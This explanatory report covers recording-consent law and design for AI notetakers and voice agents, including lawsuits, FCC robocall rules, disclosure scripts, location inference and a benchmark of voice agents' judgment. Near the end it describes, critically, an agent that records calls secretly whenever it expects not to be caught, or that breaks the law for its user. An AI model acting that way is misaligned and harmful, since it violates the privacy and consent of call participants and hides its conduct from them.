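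Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter under BIPA in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025). They sought to represent everyone whose voiceprint Otter had collected in Illinois over the previous five years. Fireflies faces similar suits over a feature that recognises speakers. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp.*, filed in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that the software made voiceprints of participants who had never consented.

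These cases are likely to depend on what the software computes. The defence is stronger if a notetaker separates "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" and then discards the voice measurements than if it recognises Luis's voice at the next meeting. In a June 2026 case against Meta, a judge refused to end an Illinois woman's claim because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her voice recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

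Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that Meta won a different voiceprint case that September because the plaintiff had agreed to its use of his data when he opened an account. A notetaker company could try the same argument against Luis, who has an old account, but not against Priya. It is safer to recognise the voices of only those users who have signed a release, and to label everyone else from their separate audio streams or as numbered speakers.

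### How institutions have responded

The University of Washington, Chapman University and the University of California, Riverside, have barred Read AI from their Zoom and Teams meetings, UC Today reports. Brewer's lawyers, however, cited Read AI as the better example because anyone can stop it. These universities evidently didn't find that sufficient, and they may also worry about where the recordings go. Stanford advises against outside bots, citing privacy and data security, and approves Zoom's built-in AI instead.

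Other institutions have set rules for the host. UC Davis tells hosts to get verbal agreement before turning on Zoom's AI, and La Salle tells them not to use it if anyone objects. For administrative meetings, UC San Diego requires notice at the top of the calendar invitation and a "Meaningful Opportunity to Object". These rules take almost no effort and cover the time before the meeting begins, when products do worst, but they depend on every host remembering them.

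The University System of New Hampshire instead changed the default in Teams, so that since October 22, 2024, its meetings have required everyone's explicit consent to recording or transcription, according to its *Teams Meetings*. Meeting-room systems are an exception, so someone would still need to ask people sharing a room's microphone for their consent.

Corporate lawyers have begun removing notetakers before meetings start, according to a New York Times report summarized by PYMNTS. They worry mainly that transcripts create evidence, and that sharing a confidential legal discussion with an outside company's bot can forfeit attorney-client privilege. Both risks remain even if every participant consents, so the notetaker has to stay off in those meetings.

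## What must a voice agent disclose when it answers or places a call?

In the United States, a voice agent that calls someone's mobile phone usually needs that person's consent beforehand, and it must begin the call by saying who is responsible for it. No general federal rule yet requires the agent to say that it is a machine, but some states and the European Union require this. An agent that answers calls has fewer duties because federal robocall law covers only outgoing calls, though recording rules apply to both incoming and outgoing calls.

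### Permission to call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial because no person is speaking the words (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024).

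The commission refused to exempt software said to be as good as a live agent. It relied partly on an earlier ruling that the act covers soundboard calls, even though a human operator chooses which recorded clip to play. A clinic therefore probably can't avoid the rules by having an employee supervise its AI agent.

People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, trial judges in those suits no longer have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. They may well still agree with the FCC, because its ruling cites a Ninth Circuit opinion that had already described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound originated by AI.

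The consent a caller needs depends on the type of phone line and on whether the call contains advertising, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains.

| The agent calls | To give information, such as a reminder | To advertise |
|---|---|---|
| A mobile phone | Prior express consent, which can be spoken | Prior written consent |
| A home landline | Usually no consent needed, within FCC limits | Prior written consent |
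| An ordinary business landline | No consent needed under these rules | No consent needed under these rules |

If Dana's agent calls a restaurant's landline to book a table, the TCPA's consent rule is unlikely to be a problem. The rule is harder to apply if the agent calls a food truck that takes bookings on the owner's mobile phone. The owner arguably invited booking calls by publishing the number, but may not have expected a machine to make them.

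Consent to be called does not pass to the next holder of a phone number. If Priya gave her clinic a mobile number two years ago and has since changed numbers, the new holder of her old number has not consented to the clinic's calls. The FCC runs a database of reassigned numbers, and a caller who checks it has a defence if it wrongly shows that a number has not been reassigned.

The FCC passed the robocall consent order scheduled for its September 30, 2026 meeting. It released the order on October 1, and the main changes took effect on November 25, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. None of the changes Wiley lists is specifically about AI voices. But the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the draft released before the meeting, defines a robocall to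 include any call with an artificial voice, so the order also affects AI agents.

Under the new rules, if a patient tells a clinic to stop its reminders, the clinic may apply the request only to reminders and keep making automated calls about billing. A caller may also designate one exclusive opt-out method, as long as it clearly tells people what the method is. If the clinic designates a web page, it doesn't have to act when the patient tells its voice agent "stop calling me", even if the agent recognizes the request. A clinic that uses a conversational agent has little excuse for designating a web page, because the rules also let it designate an automated voice opt-out.

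Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Opponents pointed to the 2024 robocall in New Hampshire that used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in the primary. The National Consumer Law Center also warned of more deepfakes of familiar voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). The petition was still pending two weeks before the November election (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Political AI robocalls without consent*).

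### Saying that the caller is a machine

Federal rules require an artificial-voice call to identify the business or person responsible for it, but not the technology that produces the voice. The phone network's caller-ID authentication system checks only how a call was routed and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, cannot show whether AI will speak once the call connects.

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, proposed in August 2024, would require two disclosures. A company asking for consent to artificial-voice calls would have to say that these might include AI-generated calls, and each AI-generated call would have to begin by disclosing the AI. The proposal covers only outgoing calls and exempts people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to communicate. The commission also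 asked whether a special tone or an on-screen badge would work. More than two years later, the proposal still appears to be pending.

Consumer groups supported only part of it. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, argued that a simple appointment reminder needs no AI disclosure, because a human has fixed the words and it makes no difference to the listener whether the voice is recorded or synthetic. They wanted disclosure when the AI holds a conversation or imitates a particular person. Their main example was a debt collector's AI agent that asks people what they can afford and then presses them to pay, while those people believe they are talking to a human.

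The distinction between reminders and conversations makes sense, but with modern agents a single call can be both. An agent that reads out an appointment time can usually also answer a request to move it. Disclosing the AI on every call is simpler and takes about two seconds.

Bills in Congress would address the same gap. H.R. 1027 would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human, and H.R. 334 would authorize applying technical standards to systems that send AI-generated voice messages. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

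Several laws already in force can require disclosure on a phone call. They differ mainly in what triggers the duty.

| Law | When must the agent disclose that it is AI? |
|---|---|
| Utah's AI disclosure law | When a consumer clearly asks, or at the start of certain high-risk conversations with licensed professions |
| Maine's 2025 chatbot law | When a reasonable consumer could otherwise mistake it for a human in a commercial dealing |
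| California's health care law (Health and Safety Code section 1339.75) | At the start and end of a call that gives a patient AI-generated clinical information |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |

California's health care law excludes scheduling and billing, and messages that a licensed professional has reviewed. If the clinic's agent only reminds Priya of her appointment, the law doesn't apply. If she asks whether to stop taking a medicine beforehand and the agent answers, the law probably applies, and by then it is too late to make the disclosure required at the start of the call. California's older bot law, in force since 2019, covers online deception and has little effect on phone calls.

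Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay parts of the act covered the article's separate duty to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, but not the duty to inform people. A vendor could argue that it doesn't need to tell callers because its agent is obviously a machine, but that argument gets weaker as synthetic voices improve.

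For a marketing call to someone in Europe, a voice agent must disclose that it is an AI and also have the person's prior consent, which the ePrivacy Directive requires for marketing by automated calling systems.

### What "will be recorded" left out

In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a California woman says she called a Chipotle restaurant and heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". The agent that answered belonged to SoundHound, an AI company that sells phone ordering to restaurants. According to Bleicher and Landis, she alleges that SoundHound transcribed the call live, took her name and credit card details, and kept the information to improve its AI models. She also alleges that it shared call data with outside contractors.

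Her lawyers filed the case in state court in Alameda County in late July 2026. Much of it resembles the suit against ConverseNow over pizza orders, but this caller did hear a notice. Her lawyers argue that the notice disclosed the recording but not that a third company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes.

In *Busby v. Invoca*, a federal judge had already declined to treat a general announcement as consent to a vendor's recording. A notice that named SoundHound and mentioned training would give the company a much better defence, but it would put off some callers.

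The complaint relies partly on section 632.7, the California rule on mobile and cordless phones. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) point out in *The Wave Continues to Build* that this means the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a restaurant order was confidential. If SoundHound's service runs on an internet phone system, the company might cite the June ruling in favour of Papa John's in its defence.

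The complaint also alleges that calls reach SoundHound's servers before any greeting plays. The restaurant could instead have its own phone system play the notice before connecting the call to SoundHound. A caller who objected could then hang up before SoundHound received anything they said.

### The opening seconds

An agent that answers the phone can speak first, so it can give notice before the caller says anything of substance. Outgoing calls are harder because the person who picks up normally says "hello" first. The agent only needs to detect that someone has spoken, so a simple detector that measures sound levels can start the announcement without transcribing the greeting.

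If someone asks "Who is this?" halfway through the notice, a well-designed agent will answer, but it must then finish the notice. Otherwise the log may show that the notice played when the person heard only half of it.

Several disclosures are due in the same first few seconds of a call. FCC rules require the caller's identity at the beginning of the message. State telemarketing laws add deadlines, some as short as 10 seconds, for a sales caller to identify itself, according to the National Law Review. An agent that opens with a long privacy statement may identify itself too late, and many people will have hung up by then.

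### From Duplex to today's calling assistants

In May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned businesses for its users. In the recordings, Duplex booked a hair appointment and called a restaurant, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" and never telling the person who answered that it was a machine. After widespread criticism, Google promised to build in disclosure.

When Google demonstrated a revised Duplex to reporters that summer, the system took a few seconds at the start of the call to identify itself as an automated Google service and say that the call would be recorded. If the person objected to the recording, Google could transfer the call to a human operator on an unrecorded line.

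In 2025 Google added calling to its search engine. Users could ask it to phone local businesses, such as nail salons and garages, about prices and availability, and later to phone shops about stock. Google says these calls begin with an announcement that they are automated and come from Google on a customer's behalf, which tells the employee who is calling and why. Businesses can opt out of the calls, but the owner's choice about opting out isn't the employee's consent to being recorded.

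Naming the company that runs the agent also helps meet the FCC's identification rule, because it may be unclear whether Dana or the company "initiated" the call. The agent can name the company, say it is calling for a customer, and wait to give Dana's name until the restaurant needs it for the booking.

### A sample opening

Suppose Priya's clinic uses an agent from a fictional vendor, Larkline, to call her mobile phone. She agreed to automated reminders when she registered, and the clinic wants to keep a recording. The agent could open with these four sentences. The timings assume 150 spoken words a minute.

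| Words | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello, this is an AI assistant calling for Harbor Clinic, with a message for Priya." | 6 seconds | Discloses the AI and identifies the clinic, without revealing anything about her treatment to whoever picked up |
| "A company called Larkline processes what you say so that I can answer." | 5 seconds | Names the vendor and what it does |
| "May we also record this call?" | 2 seconds | Asks for permission before recording starts |
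| "You can say yes or no, or press zero for a member of staff." | 6 seconds | Makes it easy to refuse and offers a human |

The second sentence addresses a problem that a recording notice alone wouldn't address. Larkline has to process Priya's "yes" to understand it, so the agent can't wait for her spoken answer before processing her speech. The clinic would rely on her implied consent for that processing, because she heard the notice and chose to speak, and on her express consent for the stored recording. A stricter clinic could ask her to press 1 before Larkline's speech recognition switched on.

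If Larkline trains its models on calls, the clinic has to disclose this in the second sentence. Adding "It also uses calls to improve its software" would take about three seconds. If the clinic is uncomfortable telling callers this, it might reconsider the contract.

Once Priya agrees, the agent starts recording and says, "Thank you. We're recording now." This puts the announcement in the recording, as Washington state requires. Before the call ends, the agent also gives the clinic's phone number. FCC rules currently require artificial-voice messages to include a phone number, although in October 2025 the commission proposed amending that requirement, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

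The opening takes about 19 seconds, which is long for a phone call. If the clinic decides it doesn't need to record every reminder, it can drop the third sentence and shorten the fourth. The opening then takes about 15 seconds, and the clinic has less data to protect.

### Voicemail

If Priya doesn't answer, her voicemail greeting plays. She recorded it for anyone who calls, so listening to it is unlikely to breach her privacy, but the agent has no reason to store it. Nobody is there to consent to a recording, and the clinic needs only a log of the message the agent left.

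The message still counts as an artificial-voice message, so the agent should identify the clinic at the start, give a number to call, and say it is an AI assistant. It should leave out medical details because other people may hear the message. Some phones would let Priya read a live transcript of the message and pick up partway through. If she does, the agent has to stop the message and begin the full opening, since she may have missed the first few words.

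### Transfers

Suppose Dana's agent calls a hotel and the receptionist agrees to the recording, then transfers the call to the events manager, who hasn't heard the opening disclosure. Under an all-party rule, the receptionist's consent doesn't cover the manager, so the agent should pause recording when the transfer begins and repeat the disclosure to the manager. It should also pause recording during holds, because people on hold often talk to someone beside them, and the recorder may pick up a conversation unrelated to the call.

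A transfer to a human creates the opposite misunderstanding. When the clinic's agent passes her to a nurse, Priya may reasonably assume that the software is no longer on the call. If Larkline keeps transcribing to write a summary, the nurse should tell her at the start: "I'm Sam, a nurse at the clinic. The AI assistant is still taking notes. Is that all right?"

### A third person joins

Priya might put the phone on speaker so her partner can help choose a date. Her permission covers the clinic calling her and recording her words, but not her partner's. When the agent detects a second voice, it should pause the recording and tell both people that it is an AI assistant and would like to record. It can resume once both agree.

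To detect a new voice without storing a voiceprint, the agent can compare the current speaker's voice with the previous few seconds of audio and then discard the measurements. The software will sometimes mistake a television for a person, and the agent will then ask one unnecessary question.

### When another AI agent answers

If the restaurant's own AI agent answers a call from Dana's, both may announce themselves and ask permission to record. Article 50 is about informing people, not machines, but these announcements can still matter because a person may be listening. ConverseNow's staff could allegedly step in to finish complicated orders. Google's Call Screen, which answers calls on Pixel phones, shows the phone's owner a live transcript and lets them pick up at any time. It tells callers that the owner will get a copy of the conversation.

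A call between two synthetic voices might not be a "wire communication" under the federal Wiretap Act, which defines the term to require a human voice at some point. It would probably still be an "electronic communication", which the act also protects, and federal law would still require only one party's consent to record it.

Under an all-party rule, the safest approach is to give the full opening even to another agent, and to record only if that agent's operator has clearly authorised it to consent. A "yes" from the restaurant's agent doesn't prove it has that authority. If a human then comes on the line, the agent has to repeat the opening, because that person hasn't heard it.

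## What can an agent find out about location and consent?

An AI agent can often guess which state a person is in, but it can rarely be sure without asking. About one in eight US mobile numbers belongs to someone who lives outside the state the number comes from. Consent is harder to judge, because whether a "yes" amounts to consent depends on who said it, how, and whether they understood the question. When a researcher tested 28 voice systems in September 2026, the median system did no better at acting on what it heard than software that only read a transcript.

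### Five clues to location

A participant's location can decide which state's law governs a recording. An agent has five main clues to it, all of them fallible.

| Clue | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Area code | Where someone got the number | People keep their numbers when they move, and internet phone services often let customers pick an area code |
| Billing address | Where the phone bill goes | An employee's bill may go to head office |
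| IP address | Roughly where a device's traffic reaches the public internet | A VPN sends the traffic through another place, and a roaming phone may send it through its home network |
| Calendar entry | Where the organizer expected people to be, or their time zone | People join while travelling, and Central time covers both Illinois (all-party) and most of Texas (one-party) |
| The person's own statement | Where they say they are | "Washington" could mean the all-party state or the one-party capital |

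*Geographic Inaccuracy of Cellphone Samples* (Marken, Chattopadhyay and Cahn, 2019) measured how often a mobile number's area code gives the wrong state. In 12.5% of the 59,713 mobile-phone interviews that Gallup held with US adults in the first half of 2017, the person lived in a different state from the one their number came from, up from 11.7% a year earlier. The error rate for landlines was about 1%. People with out-of-state numbers were more likely to have a degree (49.1%, against 27.1% of the others), so the rate on business calls may well be higher than average.

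How reliably a mobile number shows where someone lives varies from place to place. Only 7.2% of people with Texas mobile numbers lived outside Texas, but 59.7% of people with Washington, D.C., numbers lived outside the District. D.C. requires only one party's consent to record a call, while neighbouring Maryland requires every party's, so a D.C. number is poor evidence that one person's consent is enough.

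A wrong guess about someone's location is more serious when they are in a state with stricter consent rules than the agent assumed. If Luis has a California number but lives in Georgia, an agent that relies on the number will ask for consent that the law doesn't require. If he has a Georgia number but lives in California, the agent may record him illegally. In the Gallup data, 6.8% of mobile users in California had an out-of-state number, compared with 14.3% in Florida and 23.0% in Maryland.

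In *Moving Without Changing Your Cellphone Number*, Dost and McGeeney found that 10% of US adults had an out-of-state mobile number in surveys from 2013 to 2015. They considered billing addresses as a remedy for pollsters, but noted that these were unavailable for a large share of numbers. Billing addresses help, but they can also be misleading, since a student on a family plan would appear to live with a parent.

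Both studies measured where people live, but the law may depend on where they are during the call. If someone from Atlanta takes a call in a Los Angeles hotel, their number matches their home state even though they are in California. The error rate for an agent is therefore probably higher than the published rates.

Several clues can also point to the same place and all be wrong. Suppose Priya moved from Atlanta to Los Angeles last month. Her phone number, billing address and calendar time zone still point to Georgia, but all three date from before the move, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. A newer clue that conflicts with them, such as a Los Angeles IP address, should outweigh all three.

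The best evidence of Priya's location is usually her answer to "Which state are you in right now?" Even that answer can become outdated, for example if she is driving from Arizona into California. Asking it also takes about as long as asking "May we record this call?"

### The odds for a whole meeting

Suppose Dana, in Texas, hosts a call with *n* other people in the United States and knows nothing else about where they are. Let *q* be the share of Americans who live in all-party states. Each of the *n* people has a 1 − *q* chance of living outside those states. If their locations are independent, the chance that all *n* live outside them is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one lives in an all-party state is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

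The value of *q* depends on which states count. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Introduction to Reporters Recording Guide* lists twelve states for phone calls that a participant records, leaving out Michigan. Those twelve have 120.6 million of the country's 341.8 million residents, according to the Census Bureau's *Vintage 2025 National and State Population Estimates*, as reproduced by the construction trade association AGC. That makes *q* about 0.353, so the chance that at least one of four other participants is in a listed state is about 82%.

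| States that count as all-party | One other person | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine that are all-party for both phone and in-person conversations | 33% | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| Those nine plus Connecticut, Delaware and Nevada, for phone calls | 35% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| All fourteen that appear on some list | 40% | 63% | 87% | 98% |

The number of people on the call affects the answer far more than the legal disagreement over which states belong on the list, which changes it by only a few points.

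Guests' locations often aren't independent, because people on the same call tend to share an employer or an office. If all four guests work in one building, they count as one person and the chance falls from 82% to 35%. If they work in pairs at two unrelated sites, it is 58%. Dana's customers may also be spread differently from the general population. If each guest has a 50% chance of being in California, the chance that at least one is there rises to 94%.

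Area codes improve the estimate. Applying Marken and colleagues' state rates to the Census figures suggests that about 14 million residents of the twelve all-party states have an out-of-state number. Even if all those numbers came from one-party states, their owners would be only about 6.5% of the people with one-party numbers. So if all four guests have one-party area codes, the chance that at least one lives in an all-party state is at most about 24%, compared with 82% without area codes. This assumes that everyone has a mobile phone and that the 2017 rates still hold. A company that records thousands of calls on this basis could still record many people unlawfully.

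### From a sound to an answer

Suppose the clinic's agent asks Priya, "May we record this call?" A plain "yes" or "no" is easy to interpret. "No problem" contains a "no" but means yes. "Yes, if you delete it afterwards" is conditional consent, and the clinic may be unable to meet the condition. "Mm-hmm" may mean only that she is listening. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) quotes US Federal Trade Commission guidance for telemarketers, under which "uh-huh" or "yeah" is not enough to show that a customer authorised something. That guidance isn't about recording, but a murmur is similarly weak evidence that someone agreed to be recorded.

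Fast voice agents can also act on an answer before it is complete. Xu and colleagues distinguish between whether someone has stopped speaking and whether the system has enough evidence to act. Priya might say "sure", pause, and add "but not the part about my medication." An agent that started recording during the pause would have acted too soon. The agent must also work out whether she was talking to it, since her "yes" might have been for a child in the back seat.

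Silence is weaker evidence than any of these. Priya may be thinking, or she may have muted her phone or lost the connection. Even where staying on the line after a notice counts as consent, the agent needs some reason to believe she heard the notice.

Language is another source of error. A caller who speaks little English may say "yes" out of politeness to a question they didn't understand. Software that expects English can mistake a Polish speaker's casual "no", which means "yeah", for a refusal. It helps to ask in the caller's own language and to get an answer that says what they are agreeing to, such as "yes, you can record me."

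### Same words, different sound

Even a perfect transcript can leave out evidence an agent needs to choose the right action. Mangla's benchmark, VoxParity, tests whether voice agents act on how a call sounds or only on the words. It has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including banking, healthcare and emergency services. In nearly all of them, the caller says the same words in two or more recordings, but something else in the audio changes which action is right. In one scenario, a utility customer agrees to have the power disconnected. If a medical monitor is beeping in the background, the agent should put the disconnection on hold.

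Mangla ran 28 systems from 11 vendors, scored the action each one chose, and used a separate question to check whether it had noticed the sound. The four leading systems all identified the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none applied the hold.

Some systems might have done well by guessing from the words alone, so VoxParity includes a control. Mangla gave each system the audio and then the exact transcript, and measured how much higher it scored with the audio. The baseline was the same comparison for a text-only pipeline, in which one program transcribes the call and a language model reads the result. A system passed if its gain from the audio was reliably larger than the pipeline's.

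Only 11 of the 23 systems that could take this test passed. Seven of them were commercial real-time agents, the closest to what a clinic or restaurant would use on its phone line, and only one of those seven passed.

Systems often followed the literal request even when the sound of the call gave reason for caution. They overreacted to ordinary calls much less often.

| Who chose the action | Carried out the routine request when the sound called for caution | Overreacted to an ordinary call |
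|---|---|---|
| Text-only pipeline | 58% | 15% |
| All 28 systems | 41% | 12% |
| Four leading systems | 34% | 18% |
| Human volunteers | 18% | 21% |

The volunteers, about 20 unpaid people, played the scenarios as a browser game, with the same recordings and choice of actions as the systems. The comparison is uneven because each side had information the other lacked. The game told players that the caller's voice would reveal the right action, but the systems were not told this. In 104 of the scenarios, the systems had a written policy that the players never saw. On the calls that players answered and that had an audible cue, the best system, Google's gemini-3.7-flash, scored about the same as the players, though the sample was too small to establish that they were equal.

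None of the calls Mangla describes is about consent to recording, and nearly all the scored clips use a single synthetic voice, so VoxParity is indirect evidence about consent. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect an agent that mishandles a sarcastic "yes" to a warranty to do better when the question is about recording.

### Second voices, jokes and reluctance

Before an agent can ask a second person for consent, it has to notice them. VoxParity has 36 recordings in which a second voice changes the right action, and the standard transcription program in the text-only pipeline left that voice out of 35 of the transcripts. An agent working only from such transcripts would almost never learn that anyone else was there.

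Systems that process the sound directly can do much better than those that read a transcript. In control runs with an irrelevant note in its instructions, gemini-3.7-flash scored 0.82 out of 1 on second voices when given the audio and 0.27 when given the transcript. When the note instead told it that a second voice was present, its score with the audio rose to 0.97. A separate detector that sends the model a message such as "another person is speaking" could therefore help, but Mangla's notes came from the script and were always right, while a real detector would sometimes be wrong.

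It is harder to tell who said what. Mangla cites another benchmark, MP-Bench, in which nine of ten real-time agents did worse than chance at naming the speaker in a group conversation. If Priya's partner says "yes, fine", an agent might notice the new voice but still log the consent as Priya's.

Sarcasm is even harder to handle. On VoxParity's eight sarcasm scenarios, an average of only four of the 28 systems chose the right action for the sarcastic version, and 14 never did. In one scenario, a shopper responds to a warranty offer with a sarcastic "Oh absolutely, add that on." All four leading systems recognised the sarcasm but started the sign-up anyway. Systems that did act on sarcasm tended to make more mistakes with sincere callers, so an agent can't solve the problem just by doubting more answers. A second question, such as "Just to check, is it all right to record?", would probably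 settle most cases.

Reluctance may be the most common problem for consent, because people often agree to recording without wanting it. The four leading systems acted on the speaker's words in only 6% of the cases where they had recognised panic, grief or similar alarm, but in 52% of those where they had recognised a quieter state such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm. Mangla chose this grouping after looking at the results, so it needs a fresh test. If the pattern holds, an agent may well recognise that Priya's "I suppose so" is unhappy and start recording anyway.

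A child's voice raises a different problem because a young child may not be able to give valid consent. VoxParity includes a test in which a child tries to place a bet and the agent should stop and verify the caller's age. But it has only ten scored recordings in which the speaker's age matters, too few to show how reliable agents are. Some adults also sound young, so an agent can treat a young voice as a reason to ask for an adult, but not as proof of age.

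The leading systems' main weakness was deciding how to act on what they heard. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would have raised their scores by 0.04 and perfect decisions by 0.28. Hearing the call gave 18 of the 23 systems a clear advantage over the text-only pipeline when the scenario stated how to respond to the sound, but only one system when it did not. An agent without instructions for handling second voices or doubtful answers is therefore likely to act on the words alone.

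### Recording signals between machines

Software can sometimes read a person's wishes from data about the call instead of inferring them from speech. Many business phone systems set up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), in which the devices at each end exchange short text messages about the call. *Session Recording Protocol* (Portman, Lum and colleagues, 2016), published as RFC 7866, sets out a standard for including recording information in those messages.

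Suppose Luis has a desk phone that supports the standard, and Dana's company records its calls. When the call connects, Luis's phone signals that it is "recording-aware". Dana's system must then send it the recording status (on, off or paused) and an update whenever the status changes. Luis's phone must pass this on to him, for example with an indicator on the screen. It can also send back a preference for the system to record, not record or pause, or state no preference. If he has set it to refuse recording, Dana's system can receive that preference before he speaks.

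The preference is only a request, however. If Dana's system ignores it, Luis can avoid being recorded only by leaving the call. The signal also doesn't show who is recording or how many recorders there are. If Dana uses a bot-free notetaker, the phone system probably won't detect it and so will send no signal.

Ordinary phone users rarely benefit from any of this. Priya's call from a mobile phone may pass through a gateway between the internet and the telephone network, and the gateway has no screen to show her the signal. Portman and colleagues recommend that it convey the signal in another way, such as an entry in a log file, which she would never see, or a tone on the line, which she might not recognise.

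When a device doesn't support the standard, the recording system still has to indicate the recording some other way, but a signed contract with the participant is enough. So a call could comply with RFC 7866 even if Priya heard nothing about recording during it. Compliance would not make the recording lawful in California, where a court would still ask whether she had consented.

An AI agent can easily use these signals because it can read and send them without a screen. It can safely treat "off" as a refusal. "On" is much weaker evidence of consent, since an employer's IT department may have chosen that setting for every phone in the building. The absence of a preference is not evidence of consent, because under the standard it means only that the device has not indicated one.

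## What should an agent do when it cannot verify location or consent?

An agent that can't tell where people are, or whether they have agreed to be recorded, should ask everyone on the call for permission and start recording only after each person says yes. This is stricter than the law on many calls, and users will sometimes lose a transcript. But recording without knowing whether everyone agrees puts the risk on people who didn't choose to use the agent.

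### A quiet transcript in Texas

Suppose Dana, in Austin, tells an AI agent to "transcribe my two o'clock call quietly." Four other people are expected. Luis and Omar have Texas mobile numbers, and Grace's calendar uses Central time. Priya will join late by phone, from a number the agent has never seen. Partway through the call, Luis will object to the transcript.

Texas requires only one participant's consent, and Dana has given it. The agent doesn't know whether another state's law also applies. It has area codes for only two of the four guests. Even if it had all four and they were all from one-party states, the chance that at least one guest lives in an all-party state could be as high as 24%.

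"Quietly" could mean that Dana wants an agent that doesn't interrupt with chimes and spoken updates, or one that nobody else knows about. The agent should ask Dana which in a private message before the call. If Dana only wants to avoid interruptions, a request on each person's screen will do for everyone except Priya. The case is harder if Dana wants secrecy.

### Four policies and who pays for their mistakes

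| Policy | What happens on Dana's call | Who pays if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's own state law | The agent transcribes in secret, because Texas allows it | Anyone in an all-party state, then Dana's employer if they sue |
| Follow the best guess of location | The agent transcribes in secret unless a clue points to an all-party state | People whose phone number or time zone misleads the agent |
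| Apply the strictest plausible rule | The agent asks everyone first | Dana, who may lose a transcript that the law allowed |
| Never record | The agent refuses | Dana, and anyone who can't easily take notes |

Following the user's own law is the easiest policy to build, since the agent needs only one location and can ask Dana for it. But the brokerage in *Kearney* made that mistake when its Atlanta staff followed Georgia's law while recording Californians. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several locations that could determine which jurisdiction's law an AI system should follow, including where the system or its servers operate, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. For recording, the location of the people affected fits *Kearney* best, and server location fits worst because Luis has no way of knowing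 it.

Guessing everyone's location is more accurate, but it turns consent into a bet. Suppose that asking five people takes 15 seconds, which costs $1.25 of their time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that a transcript saves $20 of work and that someone refuses on one call in ten. Asking then costs Dana's employer about $3.25 per call. Let *p* be the chance that a secret recording is unlawful, and *d* the chance that someone it records unlawfully finds out and wins California's $5,000. Asking is the cheaper choice for the employer if

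*p* × *d* × $5,000 > $3.25.

If *d* is 1 in 100, the employer should ask whenever *p* is above 6.5%. If *d* is 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises to 65%. With *p* at 24%, an agent that only minimised its deployer's costs would ask in the first case and record secretly in the second. Such an agent would ask less often the better it was at hiding the recording. These figures are invented, but that relationship holds whatever they are. The calculation also counts Luis's privacy only as damages the employer might have to pay.

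To apply the strictest plausible rule, the agent considers every place where a participant could realistically be, and rules one out only on good evidence, such as the person's own answer. A yes to "May this service record and transcribe the call?" satisfies the recording rules in nearly all of these places, so the exact list matters less. European law also requires a legal basis and more information for participants. Illinois requires written consent for voiceprints, a requirement the agent can avoid by not making any.

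Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Robocalls*, a study of automated calls around the world that used a "honeypot" of more than 100,000 phone numbers. When the honeypot answered a call, it played a warning in the official language of the country that the caller's number came from. The caller then had five seconds to hang up before recording began. The team gave this warning even though, as it notes, one party's consent is enough in most countries. It also deleted every recording shorter than five seconds, in case someone had misdialled.

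Robocallers often fake their numbers, so the honeypot must sometimes have played its warning in the wrong language. Still, a guess about location is better used to choose the language of a warning than to decide whether to give one. The team may have collected less data because of the warning, since the honeypot received far fewer calls in the periods when it answered and played it.

Zhu and Callison-Burch call systems that record only if everyone consents "least permissive", in contrast to systems that record by default and assume that anyone who objects will stay away. They suggest research on a middle option, software that leaves out only the people who opt out. On Dana's call, the agent could drop Luis's audio if the platform supplies a separate stream for each participant.

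An agent that never records protects Luis and Priya only from its own recording. Dana could open a bot-free notetaker in a few seconds, and then nobody would ask for their consent. The agent would probably protect them better by refusing and offering a workable alternative.

### Dana's instruction and everyone else's rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law when it expects the benefit to outweigh the legal consequences. Software that records calls whenever it expects not to be caught is an example. The paper argues for agents that are loyal only within the law and refuse illegal actions even when their user would benefit.

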